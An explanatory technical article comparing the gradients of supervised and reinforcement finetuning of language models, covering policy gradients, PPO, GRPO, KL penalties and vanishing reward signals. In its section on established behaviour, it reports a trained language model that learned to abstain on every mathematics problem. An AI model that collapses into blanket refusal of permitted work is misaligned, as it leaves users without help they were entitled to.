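# Supervised versus reinforcement finetuning of language models: when each gives a useful gradient

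## What do supervised and reinforcement finetuning optimise?

Finetuning adapts a language model to a particular task, or to the behaviour its developers want, by training it further after its general training on large amounts of text. Developers mostly do this in one of two ways. In supervised finetuning (SFT), they collect prompts with example answers, called demonstrations, from people or another model, and train the model to imitate those answers. In reinforcement finetuning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

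Both methods adjust the same parameters by following a gradient, and the two gradients have nearly the same formula. Yet on the same prompt, the reward gradient can be close to zero even though the model's answers are bad, and following the supervised gradient can change the model a lot and make it worse.

### Tokens, probabilities and gradient steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

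$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Every probability comes out above zero and together they sum to one, so a token can only gain probability if others lose it. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This is autoregressive generation, and it makes the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a product over the answer's tokens:

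$$p(y|x) = \prod_l p(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

In practice everyone works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, refresher slides for a course on post-training, gives two reasons: products of many small probabilities underflow on a computer, and sums are easier to differentiate.

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, written $\theta$. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, $L$, using its gradient $\nabla L$, the list of slopes of $L$ with respect to each parameter. A training step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To increase a quantity instead, the step adds its gradient rather than subtracting it. If the gradient is zero, the parameters don't change, however bad the model is.

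### The supervised objective

For a prompt $x$, SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D(\cdot|x)}\left[-\log p(y|x)\right]$$

where $D(\cdot|x)$ is the distribution from which the demonstrations come. The computation is simple. Take a demonstration, look up the log-probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens, add these up and change the sign. General training before finetuning (pretraining) uses the same loss on raw web text and code. The difference in SFT is that only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss, while the prompt's tokens merely set the context.

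The supervised finetuning loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the demonstration, not on how good any answer is. The loss is therefore just as high when the model puts most of its probability on an equally good paraphrase of the demonstration as when it puts that probability on nonsense.

### The reward objective and its gradient

Reinforcement finetuning starts from a reward function $r(x,y)$ that assigns a number to each answer, and maximises the expected reward

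$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \sum_y p(y|x)\, r(x,y)$$

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up, treating the whole answer as a single action. It abbreviates reinforcement finetuning to RFT, which other papers use for rejection-sampling finetuning. In reinforcement finetuning, the answers come from the model itself, so the distribution of answers in the average changes during training.

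It is not obvious how to differentiate $V$. The reward arrives once, after the last token, and no individual token has a correct value to aim at. Nor can a gradient pass back through the random draw of a token. But the reward of a fixed answer does not depend on $\theta$. Only the probabilities do, so

$$\nabla V(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla p(y|x)$$

The chain rule gives $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, or equivalently $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. Putting this log-derivative identity into the sum yields the policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model as a distribution over actions):

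$$\nabla V(x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p(y|x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so we can estimate it by sampling some answers, scoring them, and averaging $\nabla \log p(y|x)$ weighted by each answer's reward. The exact average over all possible answers is the expected gradient. A training run uses only an estimate from a handful of samples, which can be poor even when the expected gradient is fine.

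The direction in which SFT moves the parameters is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D(\cdot|x)}\left[\nabla \log p(y|x)\right]$$

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these gradients. Both are averages of $\nabla \log p(y|x)$, the direction that makes an answer more likely. SFT takes its answers from a dataset and weights them equally, while reinforcement finetuning takes them from the model and weights them by reward.

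### Baselines and advantages

Suppose all rewards for a prompt lie between 0.8 and 0.9. Every sampled answer then gets a strong upward push, and the small differences that ought to drive learning drown in the randomness of which answers the model happened to produce. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer. This leaves the expected gradient alone, because

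$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[b(x)\, \nabla \log p(y|x)\right] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla p(y|x) = b(x)\, \nabla \sum_y p(y|x) = b(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

A baseline does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to one and the slope of a constant is zero. A well-chosen baseline therefore reduces the noise of the estimate without biasing it, but it cannot enlarge an expected gradient that is already tiny.

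The natural choice is $b(x) = V(x)$. The difference $A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$ is the answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the model's average on that prompt. Since nobody knows $V(x)$ exactly, algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it. Lambert's textbook chapter on these algorithms, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method that takes little compute: sample several answers per prompt and use the mean reward of the *other* answers as the baseline for each. Including the answer's own reward in the mean breaks the independence condition, but with $G$ answers the only effect is to multiply each advantage by $(G-1)/G$.

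### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Sampling answers is slow, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the model is no longer the one that produced the samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = p_\theta(y|x)/p_{\text{old}}(y|x)$ and then limits how far the ratio can usefully move. It maximises

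$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

with $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. Once an answer with positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier than it was at sampling time, its gradient switches off. The same happens to an answer with negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. If a step has moved an answer the wrong way, the full gradient stays on. The clipping matters a good deal: on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with it and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. On the first step of each batch $\rho = 1$, and PPO's gradient is just the policy gradient. For language models, implementations usually apply the ratio token by token, and PPO gets its baseline from a value network, a second model that predicts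 the reward to come.

That second model is typically about as large as the first. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does away with it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$, and the rest is PPO's clipped objective. With four answers and rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58; with four equal rewards, every advantage is zero. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 answers per question. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), dropping the value network roughly halves the memory and compute of training. Dividing by the standard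 deviation is more contentious. It gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all or nearly none of the answers are right, so a variant called Dr. GRPO removes it. The drawback, according to Lambert's chapter, is that prompts with one success among many failures then count for less, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift, and the objective becomes

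$$V(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was originally meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward, but practitioners have since moved away from it. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no such penalty. When Lambert's own team trained an agent to operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero. The penalty only pulls the model back towards where it started and carries no information about which answers are right, so it cannot replace a missing reward signal.

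### The order of training and the source of rewards

The usual sequence is pretraining, then SFT, then reinforcement finetuning. OpenAI set this pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI first finetuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then had people rank four to nine model outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. It trained a reward model on the rankings and ran PPO against it on 31,000 further prompts. Human raters preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, and the PPO model to the SFT model.

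A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its training loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference in scores into the probability that $y_w$ is preferred. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged.

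For mathematics and programming, developers have largely replaced the reward model with a verifier, which checks the final answer or runs the code and returns 1 or 0. Expected reward is then the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a GRPO-style stage after each of two SFT runs. Mellum2's developers chose verifiers because every training prompt allowed an unambiguous check, and they did not want a reward model's noise to dominate the gradient. Razin and colleagues also mention task metrics as rewards, including ROUGE, which measures a text's overlap with a reference text, and sentiment classifiers. The policy gradient formula works with any of these rewards because it requires only a number for each answer.

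Running supervised finetuning (SFT) before reinforcement finetuning is a convention. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed that reinforcement finetuning can produce long chains of reasoning without any demonstrations of them. Whether SFT can be skipped depends largely on what the model can already do when reinforcement finetuning begins.

### What makes a gradient useful

A useful gradient is large enough to change the model in reasonable time and moves it towards the behaviour its developers want. A gradient can meet either condition without meeting the other.

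The gradient's size matters because a small step along $\nabla V$ with learning rate $\eta$ raises $V$ by about $\eta \|\nabla V\|^2$. At a fixed learning rate, halving the gradient's length quarters the improvement. Razin and colleagues explain that Adam, the standard optimiser, does not correct for small gradients on individual prompts, because it normalises the gradient of the whole batch. A prompt whose gradient is tiny next to the others' therefore still contributes almost nothing.

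Whether a gradient points in a useful direction depends on the behaviour we want, not only on the training objective. If $W$ measures that behaviour, a small step $\eta g$ along a gradient $g$ changes $W$ by about $\eta\, \nabla W \cdot g$, which is negative when the angle between $g$ and $\nabla W$ is more than 90 degrees. A gradient from a wrong demonstration or a flawed reward model can therefore be large and still make the behaviour worse.

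Even with a sound reward, gradient length is an unreliable guide to progress across different tasks. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used GRPO to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mixtures of tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, simple arithmetic produced squared gradient norms up to 33 times those of harder mathematics, yet it showed the smallest gains in reward after the midpoint of training. Sampling tasks in proportion to gradient size lowered that model's average accuracy on the mathematics mixture from 69.7% to 66.0%, though one smaller model improved slightly. Within a single task, larger gradients tended to accompany larger gains. Comparing gradient sizes on the same prompt is therefore much more reasonable than ranking tasks by them.

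A toy case with one prompt separates the two properties. The model has three possible replies, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001. Only C is correct, so a verifier gives it reward 1 and the others 0. Each reply is a single token, and the only parameters are the three logits, which can be set to 0, −0.408 and −6.397 to give these probabilities. The expected reward is 0.001 out of a possible 1. The only demonstration is C, and the supervised loss on it is $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$. Any improvement has to move probability to C, so the right direction is clear, and the remaining question is how large a gradient each objective gives.

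## Why can the reward gradient vanish while the model is still doing badly?

The three-reply example needs only the derivative of the softmax. Raising logit $z_k$ makes reply $k$ likelier and the other replies less likely:

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_k} = p_y\left(\mathbb{1}[y=k] - p_k\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if $y=k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the rewards and summing over the replies gives the slope of the expected reward:

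$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(r_k - V)$$

The slope for each reply's logit is the reply's probability times its advantage. Reply C has an advantage of 0.999 but a probability of only 0.001. Replies A and B have nearly all the probability, but their rewards are so close to average that their advantage is only −0.001. Every slope is therefore tiny, as the first row of the table shows. The other two rows keep the same probabilities but change the rewards.

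| Rewards of A, B, C | Expected reward $V$ | Reward standard deviation | Slope on A | Slope on B | Slope on C | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.001 | 0.032 | −0.0006 | −0.0004 | +0.000999 | 0.0012 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.800 | 0.006 | −0.00012 | −0.00008 | +0.0002 | 0.00025 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.200 | 0.246 | −0.120 | +0.120 | +0.0008 | 0.170 |

With a learning rate of 1, a step along the first gradient raises the expected reward from 0.001 to about 0.0010015. The step is in the right direction, since it raises C's logit and lowers the other two, but the gradient is very small.

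The gradient is small partly because of the softmax. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C raises $V$ by 0.01, however rare C is. But training adjusts logits, and the derivative of C's probability with respect to its logit is only $p_C(1-p_C) \approx 0.001$.

In the second row, A and B are decent replies worth 0.8. The average reward is high, but the gradient is a fifth as large as in the first row. Each new reward equals 0.8 plus a fifth of the old one. The 0.8 acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the gradient, while scaling the rewards to a fifth shrinks the gradient by the same factor. So a low average reward is not what makes the gradient vanish. In the third row, two likely replies have different rewards, and the gradient is about 140 times longer than in the first row. But nearly all of it moves probability from A to B, and the push on C's logit is slightly weaker.

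### A bound for any language model

Razin and colleagues prove that something similar holds for every model that produces its tokens through a softmax. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\, L_{\text{out}}\, \gamma(x)\, \text{STD}(x)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{STD}(x) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot|x)}\left[(r(x,y)-V(x))^2\right]}$$

Here $\text{STD}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\gamma(x)$ measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. Each partial answer has a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next token's logits with respect to the parameters. The Jacobian's operator norm is the most that a parameter change of length 1 can move those logits, to first order, and $\gamma(x)$ is the largest such norm over all partial answers to the prompt.

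The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so if the model's answers all score about the same, the gradient is small whether that score is low or high.

The inequality is more useful for showing how the gradient scales than for estimating its size. In the three-reply example, $L_{\text{out}} = 1$, and $\gamma = 1$ because the parameters are the logits. The bound is then about 0.6, roughly 500 times the true gradient length. Because it is only an upper bound, a large reward standard deviation allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

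The proof starts from the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\nabla \log p(y|x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L_{\text{out}}} J_l^\top \left(e_{y_l} - p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<l})\right)$$

$J_l$ is the Jacobian at position $l$, and $e_{y_l}$ is a vector with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. The vector in brackets has norm at most 2, so the whole sum has norm at most $2L_{\text{out}}\gamma$.

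An answer is an outlier if its reward differs from $V$ by more than a chosen threshold $c$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, caps the total probability of outliers at $\text{STD}^2/c^2$. Razin and colleagues replace each outlier's reward by $V$ and treat the correction separately.

The correction involves only outliers. It changes each outlier's reward by at most 2, and the log-probability gradient has length at most $2L_{\text{out}}\gamma$, so the correction has length at most $4L_{\text{out}}\gamma\,\text{STD}^2/c^2$.

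The remaining gradient involves only rewards within $c$ of $V$. As in the three-reply example, the slope on the logit of token $k$ at each position is the probability of $k$ times the difference between the average reward after choosing $k$ and the average reward over all choices. Both averages lie within $c$ of $V$, so they differ by at most $2c$. Because the token probabilities sum to one, each position contributes at most $2\gamma c$, and the total is at most $2L_{\text{out}}\gamma c$.

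Adding the two parts gives

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 4L_{\text{out}}\gamma\,\frac{\text{STD}^2}{c^2} + 2L_{\text{out}}\gamma\, c$$

A small $c$ shrinks the second term and inflates the first. Setting $c = \text{STD}^{2/3}$ turns both into multiples of $\text{STD}^{2/3}$, and $4 + 2 = 6$. (The best choice of $c$ would lower the 6 to about 4.8, with the same power.)

*DGRO* (2025), which proposes a training algorithm for reasoning models, adapts this proof to answers sampled from a model other than the one being trained. The relevant spread is then the variance of rewards under the sampling model.

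### A shorter proof and a tighter bound

Baselines allow a quicker derivation. The one below is our own, although *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning degrades language model agents, proves the central inequality in the same way.

Write $s(y) = \nabla \log p(y|x)$. Subtracting the baseline $V$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so $\nabla V = \mathbb{E}[(r-V)\,s]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares:

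$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le \text{STD}(x)\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s(y)\|^2}$$

RAGEN-2 leaves the second factor as it stands, but we can bound it. $s$ is a sum of one term per token, and each term averages to zero given the tokens before it. The cross terms in $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ therefore vanish, leaving $L_{\text{out}}$ mean squares. Each is at most $\gamma^2$, because the average squared length of $e_{y_l} - p$ is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is below 1. Hence

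$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le \gamma(x)\,\sqrt{L_{\text{out}}}\;\text{STD}(x)$$

For rewards between −1 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 1, so this bound is below the first one. This bound also holds for rewards outside that range. In the three-reply example, it gives 0.032, while the first bound gives 0.6.

No higher power of the standard deviation would work in general. Take two equally likely replies with rewards $0.5+\delta$ and $0.5-\delta$. The reward standard deviation is $\delta$ and the gradient's length is $0.71\,\delta$, so they shrink in proportion. Both are small when a reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score.

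### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a verifier the gradient shrinks faster than either bound requires. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, give an exact formula for a pass rate $p$:

$$\nabla V(x) = p(1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

where $g^+$ is the average of $\nabla \log p(y|x)$ over correct answers and $g^-$ the average over wrong ones. To see why, note that only correct answers earn reward, so $\nabla V = p\,g^+$. The average over all answers is zero, so $p\,g^+ + (1-p)\,g^- = 0$. Eliminating the overlap between these two equations gives the formula.

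Suk and Duan call $g^+ - g^-$, the direction that favours correct answers over wrong ones, the gradient gap. It does not shrink merely because correct or wrong answers are rare, but the factor in front of it, $p(1-p)$ for a pass rate $p$, does. That factor is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.0099 at 1%, and 0.000999 at 0.1%.

The reward standard deviation for such a prompt is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the factor $p(1-p)$ is its square. If the gap is similar, a prompt with a tenth of the reward standard deviation has about a hundredth of the gradient. The gradient in the three-reply example is therefore weaker than its reward standard deviation of 0.032 suggests.

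GRPO reduces this problem by dividing each prompt's advantages by their standard deviation. In Suk and Duan's one-step version of the algorithm, this division changes the factor $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which makes the expected gradient about 32 times larger at a pass rate of 0.1%. A real run benefits only when at least one sampled answer is correct, which at that pass rate happens in about 6% of groups of 64.

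### PPO and KL penalties

PPO replaces the expected reward with its clipped objective, so one might hope that the problem goes away. Razin and colleagues show that the two gradients stay close as long as the model stays close to the one that produced the samples. They measure that closeness by the total variation distance, $\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_\theta(y|x) - p_{\text{old}}(y|x)|$, and prove

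$$\|\nabla V_{\text{PPO}}(x)\| \le 6\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma(x)\left(\text{STD}(x)^{2/3} + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,\text{TV}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range. The extra term arises because PPO drops the gradient of clipped answers. Clipping only affects answers whose probability has changed by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, and if the distance between the models is small, such answers can't have much probability in total. On the first step of each batch the models coincide and the extra term is zero.

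Clipping can also slow the learning of a rare good answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if C starts at a probability of 0.001, PPO stops raising it at 0.0012 until the next batch of samples. A reply that starts at 0.6 can gain 0.12 before it reaches the same limit.

An older variant of PPO penalises the KL divergence between the current model and the one that produced the samples, rather than clipping. Razin and colleagues prove a similar bound for this variant, and the extra term in the bound is again zero at the start of each batch.

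The penalty in most language model recipes pulls towards a fixed reference model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, cover that case by folding the penalty into the reward:

$$r_{\text{KL}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The Chebyshev argument then holds with the standard deviation of $r_{\text{KL}}$ in place of that of $r$, up to a constant that depends on how large $r_{\text{KL}}$ can get. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so the logarithm is zero and the penalty contributes nothing. Later, the penalty can produce its own gradient.

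RAGEN-2 explains why, on a prompt where all answers score alike, most of the update comes from KL penalties and from bonuses for keeping the model's output random. The reward gradient shrinks with the reward standard deviation, while the gradients of these other terms stay roughly the same size across prompts because they do not depend on which answers scored well.

When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient. Razin, Wang and colleagues show that, for small learning rates, this prevents the gradient from growing quickly during training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\text{Var}$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts.

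### Different answers can earn the same reward

Researchers already knew that a softmax policy's gradient vanishes when the policy is nearly deterministic, because it then almost always takes the same action and its rewards hardly vary. But language models are seldom nearly deterministic over a whole answer. Even if a model gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.6%.

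Razin and colleagues' condition depends on how much the rewards vary, not how much the answers vary. In the three-reply example, the replies are split 60 to 40 between A and B, yet the gradient is tiny. It would also be tiny if a model spread its probability over a million different wrong proofs. Randomness in the model's output therefore doesn't show that the reward gradient is large enough to be useful.

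*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for answers grouped into outcomes, which are success, failure, and a safe fallback such as admitting that the model doesn't know. As the probability $p_o$ of any one outcome approaches 1, the length of the policy gradient shrinks at least in proportion to $1 - p_o$, no matter how many different answers lead to that outcome. In the three-reply example, the outcome "wrong" has probability 0.999, so $1 - p_o$ is 0.001, which is close to the gradient length of 0.0012.

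### Why Adam does not restore the signal

Adam seems made for this problem, since it adjusts the step size for each parameter. It keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient on parameter $i$ and a running average $v_i$ of its square. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, an ascent step is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

If every gradient in a run were a thousand times smaller, $m_i$ and $\sqrt{v_i}$ would both shrink by a factor of a thousand, so Adam's steps would be the same. Adam would overcome the small gradient in the three-reply example because, with exact gradients, its first step would move each logit by the full learning rate in the right direction.

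Adam makes up for the small gradient in that example because there is only one prompt, with parameters of its own. In a language model, all prompts share the parameters, and $m_i$ and $v_i$ are computed from the gradient of the whole batch. Suppose a batch also contains a prompt with two equally likely replies, one right and one wrong. Its gradient has length 0.35, about 290 times that of the three-reply prompt. Adam rescales the sum of the two gradients, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Where they push a shared parameter in opposite directions, the update follows the two-reply prompt. Razin and colleagues used Adam in their experiments and still found slow learning.

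Raising the learning rate fails for the same reason: it scales every prompt's contribution equally. If all the prompts in a batch have weak gradients, Adam enlarges what remains, which in a real run may be mostly sampling noise. The effect of noise on the parameters also accumulates. RAGEN-2 shows with a simple calculation that, for plain gradient steps with independent noise and no average direction, the expected squared distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps.

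### Established behaviour and unfamiliar tasks

Razin and colleagues name two common situations in which nearly all of a model's likely answers have the same poor reward.

The reward gradient can vanish when developers want to reverse something the model already does. For example, they may want a model to help with a kind of request it now refuses 99.9% of the time. Nearly all its samples are refusals, and a reward for helping gives these the same score even if they differ in wording and tone.

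Reward training can also create such a habit. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. They used GRPO and RLOO, whose baseline is the mean reward of the other samples. Within a few gradient steps, both methods produced a policy that always retreated.

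The advantage formula explains much of this. While fewer than 40% of attempts at the goal succeed, retreating scores better on average than attempting, so training makes retreating more common. Once the network always retreats, every sample earns 0.4, so the advantages are all zero and nothing in the reward gradient favours trying again. The outcome depended heavily on the reward for retreating. With RLOO, a reward of 0.1 drove retreats towards zero, 0.2 preserved some success, and every value tested from 0.3 upwards led to the same collapse. Arora and colleagues also found that a language model trained with RLOO learned to abstain on every mathematics problem.

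The other situation is a task that is unlike the text the model saw in pretraining. One of the datasets that Razin and colleagues examined asks for a one-sentence description of a table, but the pretrained model often just continues the input. Hardly any of the many possible continuations overlap with the desired description, so nearly all of them score about equally badly. How often this happens in real datasets is an empirical question.

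### Rare bad behaviour

The formula for 0/1 rewards is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so safety training also gets little gradient when a dangerous answer is rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt with probability $p$, and training gives that answer a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. The expected reward is then $1-p$, and the gradient is again $p(1-p)$ times a gap, but now points away from the dangerous answer. If C in the three-reply example is the dangerous reply, the slope on its logit is −0.000999, the earlier value with its sign reversed.

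The penalty therefore weakens as $p$ falls. With plain gradient steps at a fixed learning rate, $p$ falls at a rate proportional to $p^2$, so cutting the probability from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about ten times as many steps as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes the same effect on mathematics problems that a model almost always solves. Usually every sampled answer is correct, so all the advantages are zero. Even when a rare failure appears, the reward variance stays small. The paper cites earlier measurements in which training on questions with pass rates above 75% helped much less than training on questions of medium difficulty.

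Making the penalty 1,000 times larger multiplies the expected gradient by 1,000, but this helps less than it seems to because the model still rarely gives the dangerous answer. If only about one sample in a thousand contains that answer, most batches would carry no information about it, and an occasional batch would produce an enormous update.

A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 answers has a nearly perfect average reward, but it misbehaves about 100 times over a million answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about large-scale use, and adds that conditions in deployment can make failures far more common than in training, either through deliberate attacks or by accident.

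Bad behaviour can also be rare because few prompts trigger it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this case in models that always choose their most likely token, where failures are too rare to find by sampling inputs at random. One of its approaches is to search for inputs that produce the failure. Reinforcement finetuning may still not get a useful gradient from such a prompt. If the model responds badly to it every time, all its answers earn the same low reward, and the gradient on that prompt is also zero.

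## Why does the supervised gradient survive on the same inputs?

Take the three-reply model again, with probabilities 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001 for A, B and C, and train it by SFT with C as the demonstration. SFT raises $\log p_C$, whose slope on each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_C}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[k=C] - p_k$$

This gives slopes of +0.999 for C's logit, −0.600 for A's and −0.399 for B's. Each is exactly 1,000 times the corresponding slope of the expected reward when only C earns a reward. One SFT step with a learning rate of 1 raises C's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0045. A step along the reward gradient with the same learning rate raised it to 0.0010015.

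The SFT gradient doesn't depend on the replies' rewards. When A and B earned 0.8 each, the reward gradient shrank to a fifth of its previous size. The SFT gradient stayed the same, which made it 5,000 times larger than the reward gradient.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

With one correct reply and rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is $p_C$, the probability of the correct reply. Reward training therefore raises $p_C$, while SFT raises $\log p_C$. Since $\nabla \log p_C = \nabla p_C / p_C$, the SFT gradient is $1/p_C$ times the reward gradient. When $p_C = 0.001$, it is 1,000 times as large.

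The supervised gradient survives because the demonstration comes from outside the model. The reward gradient multiplies each answer's direction $\nabla \log p(y|x)$ by its probability $p(y|x)$, because the model has to produce an answer before anyone can score it. C earns full reward but appears only once in a thousand samples, so its direction is multiplied by 0.001. In SFT, C is the demonstration every time, so its direction has a weight of 1.

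We can also write SFT as a kind of reward training, with a reward only for reproducing the demonstration $y^*$ exactly and a weight of $1/p$ on that reward:

$$\nabla \log p(y^*|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{p(y^*|x)}\, \nabla \log p(y|x)\right]$$

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) derives this form and attributes SFT's poorer generalisation to the weight, which grows without limit as the demonstration gets less likely. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that the weight cancels against the probability of sampling the demonstration, so the gradient on the logits stays bounded. For a demonstrated token of probability $p$, the length of this gradient is between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, so even a very unlikely demonstration produces a gradient of ordinary size. SFT still corrects unlikely tokens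 most strongly, and Li and colleagues note that such a token may be new information or noise.

Supervised finetuning loses most of its advantage over reinforcement learning when the demonstrations are the model's own correct answers. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) considers SFT on a model's own samples after filtering out the invalid ones. The gradient equals the basic policy gradient estimate with 0/1 rewards, divided by the fraction of samples that passed. The division gives rare successes more weight, but if no sample passes, there is no data to train on and so no gradient.

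The factor is exactly $1/p$ only because C is the sole correct reply. With several correct answers, the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate is the average of $\nabla \log p(y|x)$ over the model's *own* correct answers, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves. A demonstration from elsewhere can point in another direction. Suppose B is also correct, so that the pass rate is 0.4. Dividing the reward gradient by 0.4 gives slopes of −0.600 on A, +0.5985 on B and +0.0015 on C. SFT on C has a slope of −0.399 on B, so it lowers the logit of a correct and fairly common reply. B still becomes likelier at first, because A's logit falls faster, but if training on C continues, C eventually takes nearly all the probability from both. (Whether the two objectives differ only by such weights is a question for the next section.)

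### When the supervised gradient does vanish

For single-token answers, averaging the SFT direction over the distribution of demonstrations $D$ gives

$$\sum_y D(y)\,(e_y - p) = D - p$$

where $e_y$ is again the vector with a 1 for answer $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The average logit gradient is zero exactly when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, which is also where the loss is lowest. Close to that point it must be small: if the loss is within $\delta$ of its minimum, Pinsker's inequality limits the gradient's length to $\sqrt{2\delta}$.

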